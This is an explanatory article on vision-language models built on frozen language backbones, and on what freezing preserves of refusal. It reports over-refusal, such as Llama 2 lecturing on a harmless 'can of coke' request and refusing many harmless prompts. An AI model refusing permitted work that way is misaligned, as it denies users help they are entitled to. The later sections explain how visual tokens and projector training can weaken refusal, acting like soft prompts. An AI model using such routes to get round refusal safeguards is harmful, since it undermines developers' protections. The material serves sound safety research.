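# Frozen language-model backbones in vision-language models: what they preserve of refusal and what they cost in visual ability

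## What does it mean to freeze the language model in a system that reads images?

A vision-language model takes in images as well as text and answers in text. Builders usually start from two existing networks, one that turns images into lists of numbers and a language model, called the language backbone, that produces the words. The backbone is often a chat model whose developer has already trained it to refuse harmful requests. Joining the two networks takes more training, and the builder has to decide which parts that training may change. Freezing the backbone means leaving all of its weights unchanged.

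A frozen backbone keeps its old weights, which raises two questions. How much of its refusal survives in a system that accepts images? What visual ability does the system lose because its largest part could not adapt?

Both questions matter for systems that people build on top of an existing chat model, which are the subject of most research on freezing. They matter little for the newest commercial systems. *Frontier Vision-Language Models* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the leading families, including recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models, have moved to a single network that learns from text and images together, which leaves no finished text-only chat model to preserve.

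### Where refusal sits in a language model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models* (Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues, 2021) uses a 7-billion-parameter model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The model replaces each token with its embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers (a vector). The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes information between positions in the text and transforms the vectors, mostly by multiplying them by large matrices whose numbers are the model's weights. After the last layer, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

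Training sets the weights. The training program shows the model some text, compares its probabilities with the token that came next, and calculates the direction in which a small change to each weight would have improved the prediction. Together, these directions make up the gradient. The program then changes the weights slightly in those directions and moves on to the next batch.

This process teaches a model to continue internet text, and nothing in it stops the model from helping someone build a bomb. Developers add refusal afterwards. The simplest way is supervised fine-tuning, which is more training of the same kind on example conversations, some of which pair a harmful request with a polite refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), citing earlier work by Federico Bianchi and colleagues, reports that making about 5% of the examples refusals is often enough to get safe responses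 to about 95% of toxic prompts.

Many developers add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe OpenAI's version for GPT-5. Its reward is a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score, each between 0 and 1. A dangerous answer gets a reward of zero however helpful it is, while a refusal that suggests safe alternatives can still score well. Chat models trained this way often give a cautious partial answer where older ones refused.

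Whatever the method, the result is a changed set of weights. The model has no separate refusal component that a builder could protect. The same matrices produce both recipes and refusals, so later training that alters them can alter both. In *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) found that visual training does weaken refusal.

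### From pixels to visual tokens

A language backbone accepts only sequences of vectors, so an image must be converted into one. The vision encoder, a network usually pretrained on a large collection of images, does the first half of this conversion. It turns the image into a list of feature vectors, each describing roughly one patch. A common choice is CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with their captions.

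These vectors have the wrong length for the language backbone, and their numbers mean nothing to it. The projector, a much smaller network, translates them. In LLaVA, an open vision-language model that many later studies build on, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, made the projector a single matrix:

H = W · Z

Here Z holds the image features from the encoder, W is the projector, and H holds the visual tokens, vectors of the same length as word embeddings. The backbone processes them as if they were words at that place in the text. They need not match any actual word, though. Text can only ever produce the embeddings of the vocabulary, while a visual token can land anywhere in the vector space. (Flamingo and BLIP-2, two other early systems, connect the networks in more elaborate ways.)

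### Frozen, fully fine-tuned and LoRA

A frozen language model takes part in training, but its weights don't change. In a system called Frozen, Tsimpoukelli and colleagues trained a vision encoder from scratch on about three million captioned images while keeping the language model's weights fixed. The encoder turned each image into two visual tokens, which the language model used to predict the caption. The training program measured the error, then worked backwards through the language model's layers to find how the error depended on the visual tokens, and then how it depended on the encoder's weights. It updated only the encoder's weights.

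Gradients can pass through frozen weights without changing them. During training, the encoder in effect learns which vectors make this particular language model write the right caption, while the language model's weights stay exactly the same.

Full fine-tuning is the opposite case: the training updates every weight in the backbone. Between the two lies LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced at Microsoft to make fine-tuning cheaper. Take one weight matrix W with d rows and k columns. LoRA leaves W alone and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer now computes with

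W + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r (the rank) is small. B starts out as all zeros, which means that the model behaves exactly as before until training begins.

In GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, d and k are both 12,288 for an attention matrix, so full fine-tuning adjusts 12,288 × 12,288 weights in that matrix, or about 151 million. With r = 4, LoRA trains 12,288 × 4 numbers in B and as many in A, for a total of 98,304, which is fewer by a factor of 1,536. Hu and colleagues applied LoRA to only two kinds of matrix in each layer, and the file they had to store for each new task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

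For questions about refusal, a LoRA-trained backbone belongs with the altered ones, because the model computes with W + BA, and training changes that sum. Descriptions of LoRA, including the original one, call the pretrained weights frozen because W itself does not change. Unlike full fine-tuning, LoRA confines the change to a low rank, and anyone who has kept B and A can subtract it.

### The two stages of LLaVA

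LLaVA's training causes some confusion because the language model is frozen in one stage and unfrozen in the other. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) kept both stages for LLaVA-1.5, but replaced the single matrix with a two-layer network and enlarged the second dataset. LLaVA-1.5 is the version later studies most often test.

| | First stage | Second stage |
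|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder (CLIP) | frozen | frozen |
| Projector | trained | trained |
| Language backbone (Vicuna, an open chat model) | frozen | trained, all weights |
| Data for LLaVA | 595,000 image–caption pairs | 158,000 visual instructions |
| Data for LLaVA-1.5 | 558,000 image–text pairs | 665,000 instruction samples |

In the first stage, the projector learns to produce visual tokens that the backbone can use. In the second, the whole system learns to converse about images, describe them in detail and reason about them. Liu and colleagues included LLaVA's 158,000 examples to teach those tasks, not to give the model practice at refusing requests.

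A LLaVA model therefore has a frozen backbone if training stops after the first stage, but not if it goes through the usual second stage. When a study reports that "LLaVA" answers harmful requests, the result concerns a fully fine-tuned backbone unless the researchers changed the recipe. They can easily keep the backbone frozen by training only the projector in the second stage. *Multimodal Foundation Models* (2023) reports that this was sufficient for LLaVA's chat demonstration, though training took longer.

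### How researchers measure refusal

Researchers give a model a fixed set of harmful requests and calculate the share of its answers that are unsafe. This share is the unsafe-answer rate, which many papers call the attack success rate even when the requests involve no trick.

Deciding which answers count is harder. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) counts an answer as fulfilling a harmful request if it contains substantial content that helps with the request, even if it opens with apologies. It counts an answer that begins "Sure, here is my response" but offers nothing usable as a refusal. Keyword matching, the method that needs the least compute, looks for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and gets both cases wrong. The usual alternative is a judge model, a second language model that receives the request and the answer and returns a verdict.

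Xie and colleagues checked both methods against human labels using Cohen's kappa, scaled so that 0 is chance agreement and 100 is perfect. Keyword matching scored 37.3, GPT-4o 78.9, and a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained for the task 81.0. But Llama-Guard-2, a ready-made safety classifier, scored only 39.0, so a judge model isn't automatically better than a word list. Llama-Guard-2 may have scored lower than the other judges partly because it looks for unsafe content, while the human labels recorded whether the answer helped.

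Even good automated judges have trouble with unusual inputs. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges with 6,442 human-verified samples and found that they considerably overstated how often attacks succeed. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges also contradict one another, by amounts that vary with the type of harm. A difference between two models is therefore much more reliable when one study scored both with the same judge than when the figures come from separate papers.

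A model that fails to understand a harmful request will usually not fulfil it, so counting fulfilled requests makes it look safe. When Xie and colleagues put their requests into a Caesar cipher, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model went from fulfilling 67% of them to none, because it could no longer understand them. A vision-language model that cannot read the words in a picture will look safe for the same reason.

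A model that refuses everything would have a perfect unsafe-answer rate, so over-refusal needs to be measured too. Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that a model turns down, often because they resemble harmful ones. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, asked Meta's Llama 2 chat model where to buy a can of coke and got a lecture about illegal substances. With its original standing instructions, the model fully refused 38% of their harmless prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. They attributed this to oversensitivity to particular words. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, traced some over-refusal to the stock refusal phrases in training data. Models trained only on the reasons for refusing over-refused less and stayed about as safe. When visual training lowers a model's refusal rate, then, part of the drop may be a harmless reduction in over-refusal.

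### The benchmarks

Text-only refusal is refusal when the input contains no image. AdvBench tests it with harmful requests, all phrased as commands. SorryBench (Xie et al.) has 440 requests spread evenly over 44 topics, and WildJailbreak includes harmful requests in deceptive wording. XSTest measures over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, with 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones for contrast.

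Image-conditioned refusal is refusal of a request that comes with an image, whether or not the image is itself harmful. MM-SafetyBench has 5,040 examples. *Eyes Closed, Safety On* (2024) explains that their text is usually benign, while the image carries the harmful part as a generated picture, written words or both. VLSafe has 1,110 test examples that pair an openly harmful written request with a harmless photograph. *ESC* (2026) explicitly contrasts the two benchmarks in this way. A model must first extract something from the image to fail on MM-SafetyBench. In VLSafe the whole request is in the text, so the benchmark tests whether the mere presence of an image disrupts refusal.

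The main tests of visual ability are BLINK and MMMU-Pro. BLINK is a suite of 14 perception tasks, such as judging relative depth and solving jigsaws. *Don't Show Pixels, Show Cues* (2026) uses it to test whether models can read visual information. MMMU-Pro consists of college-level questions about charts, diagrams and other images. Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) built it because some questions in its predecessor, MMMU, could be answered without the image. For example, one MMMU question asked for the stages of a virus infection shown in a figure. A text-only Llama 3 model responded that it could not see the image, but still picked the right answer from general knowledge.

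Yue and colleagues gave four text-only models ten attempts at every question and removed the questions that at least three of the models mostly got right. They also raised the number of answer options from four to as many as ten and added a version of each question as a screenshot or photo. Scores were 16.8 to 26.9 percentage points lower than on MMMU. On tests without such filtering, researchers can run a blind control, which gives the same model the same questions without the images. Questions it still answers correctly are not evidence that it used the images.

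## How can a frozen language model take in an image?

A language model with fixed weights turns a sequence of vectors into probabilities for the next word. Developers can give it image input in two ways without changing those weights. They can put visual tokens into the input sequence alongside the word embeddings, or they can insert new layers between the existing ones that add image features to the vectors at the text positions.

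### Visual tokens in front of the text

Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, write the visual-token method as one formula:

p(a | x, q) = f([Z; emb(q)])

Here x is the image, q the question and a the answer. The frozen language model is f, and emb(q) is the list of ordinary word embeddings for the question. The list of visual tokens is Z = P(E(x)), where E is the vision encoder and P the projector. The semicolon means that one list follows the other. If the encoder produces 500 feature vectors and the question has 20 tokens, the language model receives a sequence of 520 vectors.

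Because f is frozen, Z must contain all the image information the model receives, in a form that matrices trained only on text can use. The trained part can be much smaller than the frozen part. Lee and colleagues connected a projector with 50 million parameters to GLM-5.2, a text-only model with 743 billion, about 15,000 times as many.

In Frozen, the 2021 system, Tsimpoukelli and colleagues put the trainable weights in the vision encoder instead. The encoder reduces the image to a single vector, which a linear map expands to 2 × 4,096 numbers. These form two visual tokens, each the size of a word embedding. Two tokens worked better than one or four. The language model encodes positions relative to one another, so a prompt can include several images, placed anywhere, even though training always placed a single image before its caption.

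Tsimpoukelli and colleagues compare their method, Frozen, to prefix tuning, which adapts a language model without changing its weights. In prefix tuning, gradient descent finds a few vectors that go in front of every input and make the model do a particular job, such as summarizing. Frozen does the same, but its vectors differ from image to image. The comparison is relevant to refusal because it shows how much a few input vectors can change what a fixed model does.

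### BLIP-2 and its learned queries

Two visual tokens can't hold much of the information in a photograph. In *BLIP-2*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) used 32 and trained a separate network to select the visual information they contain. This network, the Q-Former (short for Querying Transformer), sits between a frozen image encoder and a frozen language model.

The Q-Former uses attention, the operation that moves information between positions in a transformer. Each position that receives information produces a query vector, and each position that supplies it produces a key and a value. The network compares the query with every key, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and returns the weighted average of the values. In self-attention, the queries, keys and values all come from the same sequence, while in cross-attention the queries come from one sequence and the keys and values from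 another.

BLIP-2's Q-Former starts from 32 learned vectors of 768 numbers each, which are the same for every image. These vectors exchange information through self-attention, and in every other block they also collect information from the image features through cross-attention. The output is always 32 vectors, whatever the image's resolution. With a CLIP encoder, the Q-Former receives 257 vectors of 1,024 numbers each (263,168 numbers in total) and outputs 24,576 numbers (32 × 768), so it has to discard or compress more than nine tenths of what it receives.

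Training has two phases. The language model takes no part in the first, which teaches the Q-Former to extract the kind of visual information that captions mention. Li and colleagues started from BERT, an older text network, added untrained cross-attention layers, and trained on a collection of 129 million images with three tasks at once:

- **Contrast.** The 32 outputs for an image should resemble the vector for its own caption more than the vectors for other captions. The program blocks attention between the learned vectors and the text here, since otherwise the answer would leak across.
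- **Generation.** The Q-Former writes the caption. Its text positions have no direct access to the image features. They can attend to the earlier words of the caption and to the 32 learned vectors, so everything the caption needs from the image has to pass through those vectors.
- **Matching.** The Q-Former judges whether an image and a caption belong together. Text and learned vectors can attend to each other freely, and the mismatched pairs include deliberately difficult ones.

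In the second phase, a linear layer converts each of the 32 outputs to the size of the language model's embeddings, and the resulting vectors go before the text in the model's input. The frozen language model predicts the caption, and gradients pass back through it, but training changes only the Q-Former and the linear layer. For the largest model, the first phase took less than six days and the second less than three on a single machine with 16 GPUs.

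Li and colleagues also tried skipping the first phase. Question-answering accuracy was much lower, and with the OPT family of language models it fell drastically as training went on. They called this catastrophic forgetting, the usual term for a network losing old abilities while it learns something new. But OPT's weights were frozen, so OPT can't have forgotten anything. Its answers got worse because the visual tokens entering it had changed.

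### Chat models behind a projector

Neither language model family in the BLIP-2 paper was a chat model. In *MiniGPT-4*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023) froze BLIP-2's encoder and trained Q-Former and connected them to the open chat model Vicuna through a single linear layer, the only part they trained. With the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna, whose embeddings have 4,096 numbers, that layer has 768 × 4,096 weights, or about 3.1 million.

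They first trained it on about 5 million image–caption pairs, which took ten hours on four graphics processors. The system had learned a good deal about images but often repeated words, broke off sentences or went off topic. To fix this, Zhu and colleagues had it describe 5,000 images at length, used ChatGPT to repair the text, checked the results by hand and kept about 3,500. A second round of training on these, in Vicuna's conversation format, took seven minutes on one processor and made the answers noticeably more fluent. Vicuna's weights stayed the same, so the change in its writing came from training about 3 million parameters outside the model.

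Enlarging the connection between the image encoder and the language model did not help MiniGPT-4. *A Review of Multi-Modal Large Language and Vision Models* (2024) reports that a version with three projection layers performed worst of the variants tested.

In BLIP-2's basic form, the Q-Former extracts the same 32 vectors from a photograph whatever the user asks. *InstructBLIP* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2023) feeds the user's instruction into the Q-Former as well as the language model. The instruction's tokens and the learned vectors share the Q-Former's self-attention layers, so the visual tokens depend on both the image and the request. For the same street scene, a question about the number of bicycles produces different visual tokens from a question about a shop sign.

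Dai and colleagues gathered 26 public datasets, trained on 13 and kept the other 13 for testing. To keep the large datasets from dominating, they sampled each in proportion to the square root of its size, so a dataset 100 times larger than another supplied only about ten times as many examples. Training updated only the Q-Former. When the Q-Former did not receive the instruction, average performance on the training tasks fell by about four points for one of the backbones.

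A drawback of this design for refusal is that, in InstructBLIP, a harmful written request also shapes the visual tokens, through a network trained on captions and visual question answering but not on refusal.

LLaVA uses a projector instead of a Q-Former. The projector translates each image feature separately, without compressing the list of features or mixing information between patches. LLaVA-1.5 divides a 336 × 336 pixel image into 14 × 14 pixel patches, which gives 24 × 24 = 576 visual tokens. *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment that used LLaVA-1.5's data for both training stages but kept the language model frozen throughout and trained only a single linear layer. The researchers wanted all the translation between images and language to happen in that layer, where they could study it.

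### New layers inside the language model

DeepMind's *Flamingo* (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022) puts only a marker in the text where each image belongs and keeps the image features out of the input sequence. Features from a frozen vision encoder first pass through a resampler, a six-layer network with 194 million parameters. It works much like the Q-Former, with learned vectors that collect information through cross-attention, and it always returns 64 vectors, even for a video.

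The language model gets at these 64 vectors through new cross-attention layers inserted between its own layers. Each text position supplies a query, and the image vectors supply the keys and values. If the text contains several images, a position attends directly only to the most recent one. The inserted layer then adds its result to the vector h that was already at that position:

h′ = h + tanh(α) · CrossAttn(h, image)

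The number α is the layer's gate, a weight learned during training. The tanh function keeps its effect between −1 and 1. The feed-forward layer that follows transforms each position separately and also has a gate.

Every gate starts at α = 0, and tanh(0) = 0. Suppose h, shortened here to two numbers, is (2, −1), and the cross-attention layer returns (0.5, 3).

| α | tanh(α) | h′ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (2.00, −1.00) |
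| 0.1 | 0.0997 | (2.05, −0.70) |
| 1 | 0.7616 | (2.38, 1.28) |

The new layers begin with random weights, so their first outputs are noise. These outputs are multiplied by zero, so the next original layer receives exactly the vector it would have received without the insertion. Because this is true of every inserted layer, the whole system initially gives the same probabilities as the original language model, with or without an image.

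The gates can learn even though α starts at zero. The gradient for α depends on the cross-attention layer's output, which isn't zero, so the first training step moves the gates. After that, gradients also reach the weights of the new layers. Alayrac and colleagues found that the gates in their smallest model moved away from zero quickly at all depths. When they removed the gating, the model's overall score dropped from 70.7 to 66.5 and training became unstable.

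Setting α = 0 guarantees the original model's behavior only at the start of training. Once the gates open, the original matrices are intact but work on altered vectors from the first inserted layer onward. The added feed-forward layers have an effect even without an image, because they operate on the text vectors. To get the original model back for a text-only request, a builder has to bypass the inserted layers, whereas with visual tokens, leaving out Z is enough.

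Cross-attention adapters are also large. For the biggest Flamingo model, Alayrac and colleagues added a cross-attention layer before every seventh layer of an 80-layer, 70-billion-parameter language model, which added about 10 billion parameters. Training used text and images from 43 million webpages, more than 2 billion captioned images and 27 million short videos, and ran for 15 days on 1,536 chips. In the smallest model, adding a cross-attention layer before every fourth layer instead of every layer made training 66% faster but lowered the model's score by 1.9 points.

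### Llama 3.2 Vision

Meta applied the same idea to Llama 3, a widely used family of chat models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes an image adapter with cross-attention after every fourth layer of the language model. The adapter adds about 100 billion parameters to the largest model, which has 405 billion. Meta also enlarged the image encoder to 850 million parameters, partly by adding eight gated self-attention layers.

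Llama 3.2 Vision, which Meta released in September 2024 with 11 and 90 billion parameters, builds on the text-only Llama 3.1. It was trained in two stages, which *VLMs Can Aggregate Scattered Training Patches* (2025) summarizes as pretraining on a large, noisy collection of images with text, then fine-tuning on smaller, better data. *Llama Herd Expands*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Meta froze a Llama 3.1 model and trained the added image encoder and cross-attention layers. In Flamingo, by contrast, the image encoder was frozen too.

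Freezing was meant to protect the model's existing text abilities. Vercel, which offers access to the 11-billion-parameter Instruct version, describes it as the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with its weights frozen, which preserves text generation and instruction following. In principle, a developer can then add images to an application without retesting everything it does with text.

The Llama 3.2 Vision model card, as reproduced in NVIDIA's *llama 3.2 11b vision instruct*, describes a separately trained vision adapter, as well as supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that make the tuned versions helpful and safe. It doesn't specify which weights this safety training changed. If the language weights stayed frozen throughout, as Vercel's description implies, any safety training of those weights took place before Meta attached the image parts, and later tuning on images could change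 only the encoder and the adapter. If Llama 3.2 Vision refuses a harmful request about an image, the refusal could therefore come from the frozen backbone, the tuned image parts, or both.

### Which backbones had any refusal to preserve?

The table compares the systems. The parameter counts for MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA follow from the dimensions of a single linear layer feeding the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna.

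| System | Trained | Frozen | Trained parameters | Was the backbone a refusal-trained chat model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | vision encoder with its linear map | 7B language model | 40M | no, trained only to continue web text |
| Flamingo (largest) | resampler, gated cross-attention layers | vision encoder, 70B Chinchilla | 10.2B | no, trained only to continue text |
| BLIP-2 | Q-Former, linear layer | image encoder, OPT or FlanT5 | 188M in the first phase, 103M–108M in the second | no; FlanT5 had instruction training only |
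| MiniGPT-4 | one linear layer | image encoder, Q-Former, Vicuna | about 3M | partly, by imitation |
| InstructBLIP | Q-Former | image encoder, FlanT5 or Vicuna | about 188M | no with FlanT5, partly with Vicuna |
| LLaVA, first stage | projector | CLIP, Vicuna | about 4M | partly, by imitation |
| Llama 3.2 Vision (11B) | image encoder, cross-attention layers | Llama 3.1 8B | about 3B | yes, in the Instruct version |

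Flamingo, Frozen and BLIP-2 are the classic examples of vision-language models built on a frozen language model, but they can't show whether refusal survives. Their backbones were trained to continue text or follow instructions rather than to refuse requests, so freezing them preserves their tendency to comply. Li and colleagues acknowledge that BLIP-2 inherits the risks of its language models, including offensive language, because it uses them frozen. Alayrac and colleagues expect the same of Flamingo.

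Vicuna is a borderline case. Its developers fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared on ShareGPT.com. Some of those conversations presumably contain refusals, so Vicuna could have learned to refuse by imitation, without a separate stage of safety training. Any refusal behavior it has may well be weaker than that of a model deliberately trained to refuse. This matters because many studies use Vicuna as their starting point.

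The same system name can cover different language models. Dai and colleagues, for example, trained their own Vicuna versions of BLIP-2 because the original release had none. A result for "BLIP-2" or "InstructBLIP" is therefore little evidence about refusal unless the reader knows which language model was used.

### What does a projector learn?

In *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs*, Gröger, Ouerghemi and colleagues (2026) found that LLaVA's first stage teaches the projector something much cruder than which visual features correspond to which words. Earlier results on that stage conflicted. One project found that builders could skip it, while another got better results by extending it to 2.5 million captions.

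Gröger and colleagues varied the amount of caption data in the first stage, gave every model the usual second stage, in which the language model trains too, and then tested the models on 16 benchmarks. Between 10 and 20% of LLaVA-1.5's 558,000 image–text pairs produced most of the benefit, and the gains leveled off at 30 to 40%. A different dataset, more than twice as large, did no better. They used a small language model, with 1.4 billion parameters, because the experiment required many training runs.

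Next they trained two projectors on different caption datasets and blended their weights:

W = (1 − α) · W₁ + α · W₂

This α is a mixing proportion, unrelated to Flamingo's gates. Every tested blend of two projectors scored higher on average than either original, and an even mixture scored highest. This suggests that the projectors had not each learned a precise dictionary from features to words, since averaging two such dictionaries should have produced nonsense. Many different projectors therefore work, but averaging two of them works only if both started from the same random weights. When Gröger and colleagues blended two projectors that had started from different weights, a captioning score of about 80 fell to 0.7 for an even mixture.

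These results suggested that a projector mostly has to move image features into the region of vector space that the language model is used to. If so, a formula might replace the training. Gröger and colleagues measured the mean of the image features and the mean of the word embeddings, as well as the directions in which each set varies most and the amount of variation along each direction. Their method, called PORTAL, computes the projector's first layer from these statistics:

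W₁ = V_t · diag(σ_t / σ_s) · V_sᵀ  and  b₁ = μ_t − W₁μ_s

The subscripts s and t mark the image side and the text side. V holds the 512 directions of greatest variation, σ the standard deviation along each, and μ the mean. The map matches these directions by rank, the strongest on the image side with the strongest on the text side, and rescales each one. Suppose image features have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 along their strongest direction, while word embeddings have a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.01 along theirs. The method then maps a feature value of 14 to 0.03, because each is one standard deviation above its mean.

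Matching such simple statistics can be enough because the language models in the study normalize vectors before comparing them in attention, so only their directions matter. Gröger and colleagues prove that if all vectors had the same length, the spread of their directions would depend only on their covariance, which PORTAL copies. For example, if the variation were spread evenly over 100 directions, the cosine similarity between two random vectors would have a standard deviation of 1/√100 = 0.1. Real vectors differ in length, so the researchers also measured the spread directly. It was 0.23 for the image features and 0.05 to 0.06 for the word embeddings. PORTAL closed most of that gap, with a spread of 0.09 to 0.10 in its output, while a random projector left the spread at 0.23.

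After the usual second stage, PORTAL beat the trained projector in three of seven combinations of encoder and language model, and reached 98% of the projector's average score in the other four. It needed no captions. Its shortfalls were mainly in reading text and charts, which probably require finer spatial detail than means and variances can provide.

But this result depends on the second stage, in which the language model adapts to the projector's output. PORTAL pairs directions by how much they vary, not by what they mean, so the direction that varies most among images may be paired with an unrelated one among words. A language model can learn to use these mismatched pairs if it is being trained. With Vicuna and a CLIP encoder, even a random projector that had skipped the first stage reached 93.5% of the standard score. A frozen backbone can't adjust in this way, and Gröger and colleagues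 did not test one in their main comparison. Their findings explain why LLaVA's first stage doesn't need to be precise, but they don't show that a coarse projector is good enough when the backbone stays frozen.

In that case, the projector seems to do much more. Lee and colleagues kept GLM-5.2 frozen and trained the projector on 131,072 conversations about images, then with reinforcement learning on math problems shown as pictures. To find where the system recognizes an object, they applied a simple linear classifier directly to the projector's output. It distinguished the object in a picture from the background with a score of 0.96, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The language model's 78 layers added at most 0.03 to that score. This suggests that the encoder and projector supply the concepts, and the language model mainly translates them into its own vocabulary.

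The visual tokens nevertheless look very different from words when they enter the model. This separation between image and text vectors is called the modality gap, and in GLM-5.2 it closes only gradually across the layers. The cosine similarity between the average image vector and the average text vector was 0.02 at the input, where the two were nearly at right angles, and rose to 0.46 by layer 12 and 0.91 by layer 77.

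GLM-5.2 normally works through a problem in a reasoning section before it answers, but that section was empty in the conversations used to train the projector. After this training, the system tended to respond to images without reasoning, even though the language model's weights had not changed. Reinforcement learning restored the reasoning, again by changing only the projector.

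## What does freezing guarantee about refusal, and what does it leave open?

Freezing the language model guarantees that its refusal behavior stays the same for requests without an image. Its behavior can still change when a request includes an image, because training a projector can change whether the model reasons before it answers.

### The text-only guarantee

The original chat model answers a question q by computing f(emb(q)), where f is again the language model. With an image, the vision-language model computes f([Z; emb(q)]), where Z is the list of visual tokens. Without an image there is no Z, so it also computes f(emb(q)). The weights and input are then the same as in the original model, so the probabilities are the same at every step of the answer. If the original model refuses a certain text-only request 97% of the time, so does the vision-language model.

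Iskandar, Selvan and Victoroff (2026), in *Projector Is All You Train*, make this argument for models that read 3D scans of objects. When they trained only the projector, they could use the original model's language scores for the new system.

The new system also inherits the original model's over-refusal and every jailbreak that works on it in text. Freezing would preserve whatever level of refusal the backbone has, and that level varies between models. Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, put 330 harmful requests to several open chat models. They rated 94% of a Llama 3 model's answers safe, but only 55% of a Mistral model's. The ratings came from Llama-Guard-2, which agreed poorly with human labels in the comparison by Xie and colleagues. But the gap is consistent with how the models were made, since Meta trained Llama 3 to refuse and Mistral released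 its model without safety training.

### Conditions for the guarantee

The system prompt has to stay the same because it's part of the model's input. It contains the developer's standing instructions and comes before the user's message. *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (2024) found that safety instructions in the system prompt don't clearly help a model recognize harmful requests, but do make it more likely to refuse in general. Dropping them can therefore lower refusal even if the weights don't change. Iskandar and colleagues trained with system prompts that told the model to answer a question about a 3D object. A builder who left such a prompt in place for ordinary text requests would lose the guarantee. The chat template, the fixed markers that separate the turns of a conversation, also has to stay the same.

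The guarantee also requires that the input contain no visual tokens. When Lee and colleagues tested a later model, GLM-5.3, without images, they removed the placeholders that normally show where an image goes. A blank white picture would not have been equivalent, because the projector turns it into visual tokens like any other picture. The guarantee doesn't cover a text question that follows a photograph in the same conversation, because the photograph's visual tokens are still in the sequence.

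Adding tokens that a model can produce takes some probability from every other token. Iskandar and colleagues avoided this problem because the two tokens they added, which mark the start and end of the 3D data, could be used only as input.

The backbone must not contain a merged LoRA update. Iskandar and colleagues also trained versions with LoRA, merged the update into the language model and retested it on text. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 fell from 72.5 to 10.4 on an instruction-following test and from 87.0 to 0.6 on school mathematics, largely because it no longer wrote coherent answers to open-ended questions. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model lost 16 points on the instruction-following test and none on mathematics. The researchers deliberately did not tune their training settings much, so more tuning might reduce the losses. These tests don't measure refusal, but they show how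 far a LoRA update can move a model from its original behavior.

Finally, in designs with cross-attention adapters, text-only requests have to skip the inserted layers, or those layers have to add exactly zero.

A builder can check all of this without a judge model by giving both systems the same text prompts and comparing their next-token probabilities. If the probabilities differ by more than rounding error, one of the conditions has failed.

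### Inputs that refusal training never covered

Attaching an image does not change f, but it gives f an input that the original chat model never received. Refusal training adjusted the weights until f produced refusals for certain sequences of word embeddings. It did not directly constrain f's output for other vectors.

By cosine similarity, visual tokens can be almost as far from word embeddings as random vectors are. In GLM-5.2, Lee and colleagues compared each visual token with every word embedding in the vocabulary. The best matches averaged a similarity of 0.059, compared with 0.057 for random vectors of the same length.

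Vectors outside the vocabulary can also make a model produce a wider range of outputs than words can. In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) kept the weights of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model fixed and gave it each of its 32,000 tokens in turn, which produced 24,426 different continuations. By adjusting a single free vector instead, they found 46,812 different ten-token continuations, and their search was not exhaustive.

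*ETA* (Ding, Li and Zhang, 2024) tested whether this freedom weakens refusal by replacing every visual token with the nearest word embedding, which turned some offensive images into strings containing harmful words. The unsafe-answer rate fell by 7%. This is only indirect evidence about freezing, because the models' backbones had gone through visual training. The replacement also discards visual detail, so some answers may have become safer because the model received less information about the image. The method would probably produce gibberish with GLM-5.2's projector, whose outputs are hardly closer to the nearest word embedding than expected by chance.

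*Risk Awareness Injection* (2026) describes a related pattern. The researchers used unsafe keywords to locate the region of a model's internal space that represents danger, then measured how close the visual tokens came to it. The visual tokens were further from this region in attacks that succeeded than in attacks the model refused. This is a correlation, but it suggests that a harmful image can be clear enough for the model to use and still not register as harmful.

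How much this matters depends on where the harmful content is. If the user types a harmful request and attaches a holiday photograph, the frozen model still receives the words it learned to refuse, though the visual tokens may outweigh them. If the harmful content is in the picture, the text may contain no such words. How often either kind of request gets an unsafe answer has to be measured, because it can't be derived from the theory.

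### How a projector can act as an instruction

Projector training usually minimizes

L(θ) = −(1/N) · Σ log p(aᵢ | xᵢ, qᵢ)

where θ stands for the projector's weights, N is the number of examples, and aᵢ is the recorded answer to question qᵢ about image xᵢ. Each training step makes the recorded answers more probable. If they are all helpful responses, the training favors any feature of the visual tokens that makes the frozen model more inclined to respond helpfully. No example penalizes the projector for having the same effect on a harmful request.

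The projector can produce such an effect simply. In the design Lee and colleagues used, its final step adds the same learned vector to every visual token, whatever the image shows. Researchers call learned input vectors like these, including those in prefix tuning, soft prompts. Iskandar and colleagues suggest that training a projector is much like searching for the best prompt for a task.

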